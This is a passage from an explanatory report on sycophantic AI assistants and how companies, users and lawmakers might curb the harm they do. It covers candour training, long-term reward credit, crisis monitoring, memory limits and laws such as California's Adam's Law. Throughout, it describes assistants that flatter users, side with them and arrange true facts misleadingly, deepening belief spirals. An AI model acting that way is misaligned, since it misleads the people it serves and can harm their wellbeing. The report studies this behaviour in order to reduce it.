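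On its own, candour prevents 278 harms and the programme prevents 98. Once the assistant is candid, adding the programme prevents only 9 more, because most of those 98 harms also required a sycophantic assistant.

More generally, let $p$ be the share of users who are susceptible and $f$ the share of those whom the programme protects. Among a million users,

$$\text{candour prevents } 100\,(1 + 89p), \qquad \text{the programme prevents } 9{,}800\,pf$$

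A larger share of susceptible users would not by itself reverse the ranking. A programme that protects half of them prevents fewer harms than candour however common they are, and one that protects all of them prevents more only if more than one user in nine is susceptible. Treating harms to susceptible users as more serious doesn't reverse the ranking either, because candour prevents 180 of those harms and the programme prevents 98.

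The ranking is more sensitive to how well candour works. If training closes less than about 35% of the gap between the two assistants, the programme prevents more harm. If candour helps ordinary users but not susceptible ones, each option prevents 98 harms. The programme also prevents more harm if the candid assistant is so cold that it drives away people it was helping and causes more than 180 new harms.

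### Training

There is good evidence that training can change an assistant. OpenAI removed GPT-4o's flattery by restoring an earlier version, and GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o on the DelusionEval test. The evidence that users end up better off is weaker. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the neutral assistant left people only slightly more satisfied with their social lives than the sycophantic one did.

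Judging one reply at a time may also miss harm that builds up over many replies. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe someone who keeps asking an assistant about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time. If the assistant repeats it for weeks, it can stop the person from facing a more likely explanation, even though no single reply looks bad enough to penalise.

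Anderson and colleagues want developers to reward long-term outcomes instead, such as less regret, more accurate beliefs and progress towards the user's own goals. The difficulty is deciding which replies deserve the credit. If someone receives 500 replies in a month and then fills in one survey, the developer has one score to spread over all 500. They describe three ways to deal with this, starting with the cheapest:

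- Score features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it keeps sympathy apart from agreement. "That sounds hurtful" is sympathy, while "she is clearly excluding you" endorses a theory.
- Train another model to predict how a conversation will turn out, and credit each reply with the change in that prediction.
- Collect the later outcomes of whole conversations, and train the assistant to prefer the kind that ended well.

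The prediction method credits each reply with the change in the predicted score that follows it. Suppose the predicted score for Nadia's month starts at 70 out of 100, then falls to 68 after the first reply, 61 after the timeline, and 52 after the assistant sides with her against her friend. These replies get −2, −7 and −9. The credits add up to −18, the full drop from 70 to 52, so an assistant can't accumulate a high total over a conversation that lowers the predicted score.

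This helps only with assigning credit, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. Someone still has to choose what the predictor predicts. If it predicted regret, Nadia's month would score well, because she regretted nothing. Follow-up surveys would also have to ask about other things, such as whether she still had lunch with her friend. The paper is a proposal and doesn't test any of these methods.

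Developers can also train a model towards a written description of the character they want. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, for example, includes guidance on honesty and users' reliance on the assistant. Written guidance can address a harm that nobody yet knows how to score. But it describes only what the developer intends, and the results can be uneven, as they were for Anthropic's models in DelusionEval.

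The main drawback of training an assistant for well-being is that it may become preachy. Heavy-handed guidance can also make people resist it. Anderson and colleagues therefore ask companies to offer at least one optional mode rather than replace the default assistant. In this mode, users would pick a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any pushback, and the user could overrule it.

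An optional coach setting makes sense for people who know they want a coach. Nadia thought she already had an honest adviser, so she would have had no reason to look for the setting. For belief spirals, it seems better to make candour the default and let people choose something softer.

Some people would prefer to change the product around the model rather than the model itself, because it is quicker. But Anderson and colleagues argue that a model trained for approval will keep working against the product's safeguards. Tests by Vishwarupe and colleagues give this some support, since the same added instruction worked well with one model and had no effect on another.

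### The live conversation

A company can also look for conversations that are getting worse and have the assistant respond differently. Anderson and colleagues suggest warning signs: a user who keeps asking for reassurance, grows more certain on weak evidence, becomes more distressed, loses sleep, or consults the assistant about ordinary decisions. The assistant could first slow down and describe the pattern, then suggest outside help if that doesn't work. In the third week, for example, Nadia's assistant could have pointed out that she started with a question about one meeting, and asked what she had learned since then that ruled out an oversight.

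The evidence here is mixed. In the test by Sterna and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Instant detected a crisis fairly early but didn't respond well to it. Products also vary widely in how often they refer people to specific sources of help. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites a comparison in which general-purpose chatbots gave specific referrals 73% of the time and companion chatbots 11%.

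A referral may not be enough, either. By OpenAI's account, Adam Raine received many. And a crisis line would be the wrong referral for someone like Nadia, who needed to talk to her manager or take her friend's opinion more seriously.

Changing course may also be hard because the assistant's earlier replies are still in the conversation and may keep steering it toward the same behavior, as the analysis by Mehta and colleagues suggested. If so, an assistant might recover more easily in a new conversation, with a neutral summary of the old one, than by trying to reason against its earlier replies in the same conversation.

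False alarms are a serious problem because harm is rare. Suppose that 396 of our million users are heading for harm, and that a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It finds 356 people at risk and flags about 10,000 others, so roughly 28 out of 29 alarms are false.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the assistant asks a gentle question, 10,000 people find the conversation slightly odd for a moment. But a bill that Virginia's legislators sent to JCOTS for study would require companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours when a user shows signs of a mental health crisis. A false alarm could send a police officer to someone's home, and people who hear of this may stop telling assistants that they feel low.

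Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. To notice a change over three weeks, a company has to keep three weeks of conversations, and someone else may later acquire them. Character.AI planned to auction its platform on 1 December 2026, along with the private chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. Over 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to minors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the plan, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

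### The interface

Companies also decide what an assistant remembers, when it interrupts people and how human it seems. JCOTS found little evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, though some trials in earlier sections are relevant.

The case for limiting memory is fairly good, since memory profiles made several models more agreeable in the study by Jain and colleagues. But people would have to explain themselves again in every conversation, and someone who has had a psychotic episode may want the assistant to remember it. Limits on memory also conflict with monitoring, because an assistant with no record of earlier conversations can't detect that a user has become more certain since last week. A company could keep a record for safety checks that the assistant can't use in conversation, though this brings back the privacy problem. The company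 could also have memory notes include a user's doubts as well as their beliefs.

Reminders to take a break are easy to add, but they don't fit Nadia's problem. Several laws set the interval at three hours, and her conversations might each have taken ten minutes. The two-week break that Zhao and colleagues tested had a small benefit, but that doesn't show that a pop-up message would help. JCOTS recommends reminders every two hours, along with a summary of the user's activity after each session and on their account page. The summaries might help Nadia more, because they could show her how often she had come back to the same subject.

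JCOTS also suggests making the default assistant less human by avoiding personal pronouns, simulated empathy and romance, with other versions available to people who create an account. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives this some support, but in Fang and colleagues' trial, the expressive voice seemed better than text for the people most at risk. A less human default could therefore be worse for some of the people it is supposed to protect.

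Companies have introduced safeguards for minors. According to JCOTS, OpenAI predicts users' ages from their behaviour and gives those who seem to be under 18 a restricted version of ChatGPT. Google stops its chatbot from simulating intimacy with minors or acting as their companion. Meta lets parents block AI characters, and Character.AI has banned open-ended chats for minors.

Companies publish little about these measures, so it is hard to tell how well they work. Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, still rates these companies' chatbots as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk". JCOTS adds that parental controls leave parents to manage different settings on every product their children use.

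### The user

Some users have found their own ways to deal with sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. People gave ChatGPT business ideas they knew were bad to see whether it would flatter them. They also asked another assistant the same question, asked it again with a different slant, or pretended to be somebody else.

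A good way for Nadia to test the assistant's agreement would have been to open a new conversation, with memory off, and write as her manager: "I left a colleague off an invitation because she doesn't work on the project, and now she thinks I'm excluding her. Am I in the wrong?" If the assistant sided with the manager as readily as it had sided with her, its agreement was no evidence that she was right. She had misjudged how often the assistant would agree with her if she were wrong, and this test would have given her a rough idea.

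Users also tried to get better replies. An estimated 8% of the discussions, based on keywords, concerned custom instructions or prompts for reducing sycophancy. Some people told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning or asked it what they were overlooking. Others found that it followed instructions better when they told it what to do rather than what to avoid.

Users also tried asking questions that didn't hint at the answer they wanted. One user got a more balanced reply by asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas than by mentioning feeling ill and asking whether bananas are an allergen. Nadia might ask, "Who normally gets invited to a project meeting?"

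When none of this worked, some people skipped the compliments, switched to another assistant, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. The companies give similar advice. OpenAI recommends custom instructions, and Anthropic suggests neutral wording, checking other sources, starting a new conversation and talking to someone you trust.

These reports describe what people do, but nobody in the study tested whether it works. Some tactics probably work less well than they seem to. Skipping the compliments doesn't help if the assistant has also chosen its facts to suit you. An assistant told to criticise everything is no more informative than one that praises everything, because neither one's reply depends on whether the idea is good. Some users also complained that custom settings made ChatGPT less intelligent.

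A bigger limitation is that these tactics come from people who had already noticed the flattery. Somebody in a belief spiral may see no reason to test for it. General warnings could reach such people earlier, but in simulations by Chandra and colleagues, even a perfectly rational user who knew the bot's strategy was at some risk.

The Reddit study suggests teaching people within the product, by asking new users about their preferences during the first few weeks and showing them how to change the settings. This reaches people before they need it, so someone who has already learned the change-of-sides test may remember it when things are going badly.

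Helping users is probably the least intrusive of the five approaches, since nobody has to read their messages or restrict what they can do. But it gives them more work, and a company can leave a fault in place with the excuse that users were warned.

### Outside rules

American states have passed most of the laws aimed specifically at these harms. JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and 16 of those bills had become law by the end of July.

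| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Detect suicidal users and refer them to help; regular reminders that the companion is AI |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Similar, plus break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content for known minors |
| Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 | Take effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosures and safety protocols |
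| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed on 10 September 2026; most duties begin on 1 July 2027 | Limits on memory, time and flattery for children |

The details for New York come from Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), and those for Oregon and Washington from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, comes closest to addressing joint harm. It applies to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that this probably includes some general-purpose assistants. The law sets defaults for children that only a parent can change: push notifications and memory between conversations are off, and use is limited to one hour at a time and two hours a day (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

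Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to be sentient, expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. Another clause covers praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". If Nadia had been fifteen and the dispute had been with a teacher, the flattery clause still might not have helped much, because her assistant rarely praised her. It accepted her account and arranged true facts misleadingly, which no clause covers. Turning off its memory would probably have helped more.

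If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it has to notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes the alert to parents as compulsory, but the law allows either response, which matters for a child whose home is part of the problem.

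Companies that break the law face penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. They must also undergo independent safety audits starting by 2029, but those with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which may leave out many companion apps.

There is no evidence yet on whether Adam's Law works, because its main duties haven't begun. The law also seems to leave a gap, because it removes SB 243's break reminders for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the new time limits don't start until July.

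SB 243 has been in force for eleven months. It requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must publish data from the reports, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The data could eventually show how companies handle suicidal users, but it would show little about people like Nadia.

These laws protect adults much less than children. In California, SB 243 gives adults crisis referrals and a notice if they might mistake the chatbot for a person. One reason for the focus on children is a White House executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety. JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because of the order.

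Under Adam's Law, companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong explain that phones and app stores will give apps a user's age range. For people using a web browser, the draft regulations allow age checks by facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic methods, but not by simply asking users their age. Adults may therefore have to give companies more personal information to protect children's privacy.

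*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for a technology think tank, argues against age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose would rely on transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and worries that broader rules could cut children off from useful tools. JCOTS answers the general argument for waiting with the example of social media, where voluntary commitments mostly failed and research came too slowly to guide policy. It accepts that legislators would be acting on untested solutions, and recommends reviewing the results after a year. That is sensible if legislators are willing to repeal a rule that doesn't help.

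Companies also influence the rules. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported Adam's Law. But McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes technology companies trying to word state laws to exempt some of their main products.

Federal law could change these rules. The House passed a package of children's online safety bills on 29 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). It would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. A Senate committee later advanced four rival proposals, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). A separate Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate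 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on its final wording, that draft could prevent Adam's Law from ever taking full effect.

### If users prefer the agreeable version

All of these interventions could fail if people move to a more agreeable product. When Ibrahim and colleagues offered a choice of assistants, 55% of people picked the sycophantic one. If the same share of our million users left the newly candid assistant for a sycophantic rival, candour would prevent 125 harms instead of 278, still more than the programme's 98. But if 80% of susceptible users and 55% of the others left, candour would prevent only 80 harms, fewer than the programme, because the users with the most to gain from it would be the most likely to leave.

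Users who leave a general-purpose assistant may also end up with a worse product, such as a companion app that seldom refers people to help. This is the best argument for regulation, since a law can hold every company to the same standard, so that none loses customers by going first. A law wouldn't stop people from running a downloadable model on their own computers, but most people won't go to that trouble. Too much agreement can also drive users away, as it did for some ChatGPT users in the Reddit study.

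Users can have good reasons for wanting an assistant that takes their side. In the same study, roughly 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy and similar behaviour, while 9% expressed serious concerns. People who valued it were often dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or a lack of friends. Some said that ChatGPT's support had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few said it had saved their lives. We can't check these accounts, and a person in a belief spiral might say similar things. But an assistant that questions everything would be cruel to somebody whose partner really is abusive, or whose manager really is pushing them out.

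An assistant can, to some extent, support a user without agreeing with them. In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, the chatbot's choice of examples seemed to do more damage than its praise. Nadia's assistant could have been just as kind about the missed promotion and still asked her, before writing the timeline, what friendly things her manager had done that month.
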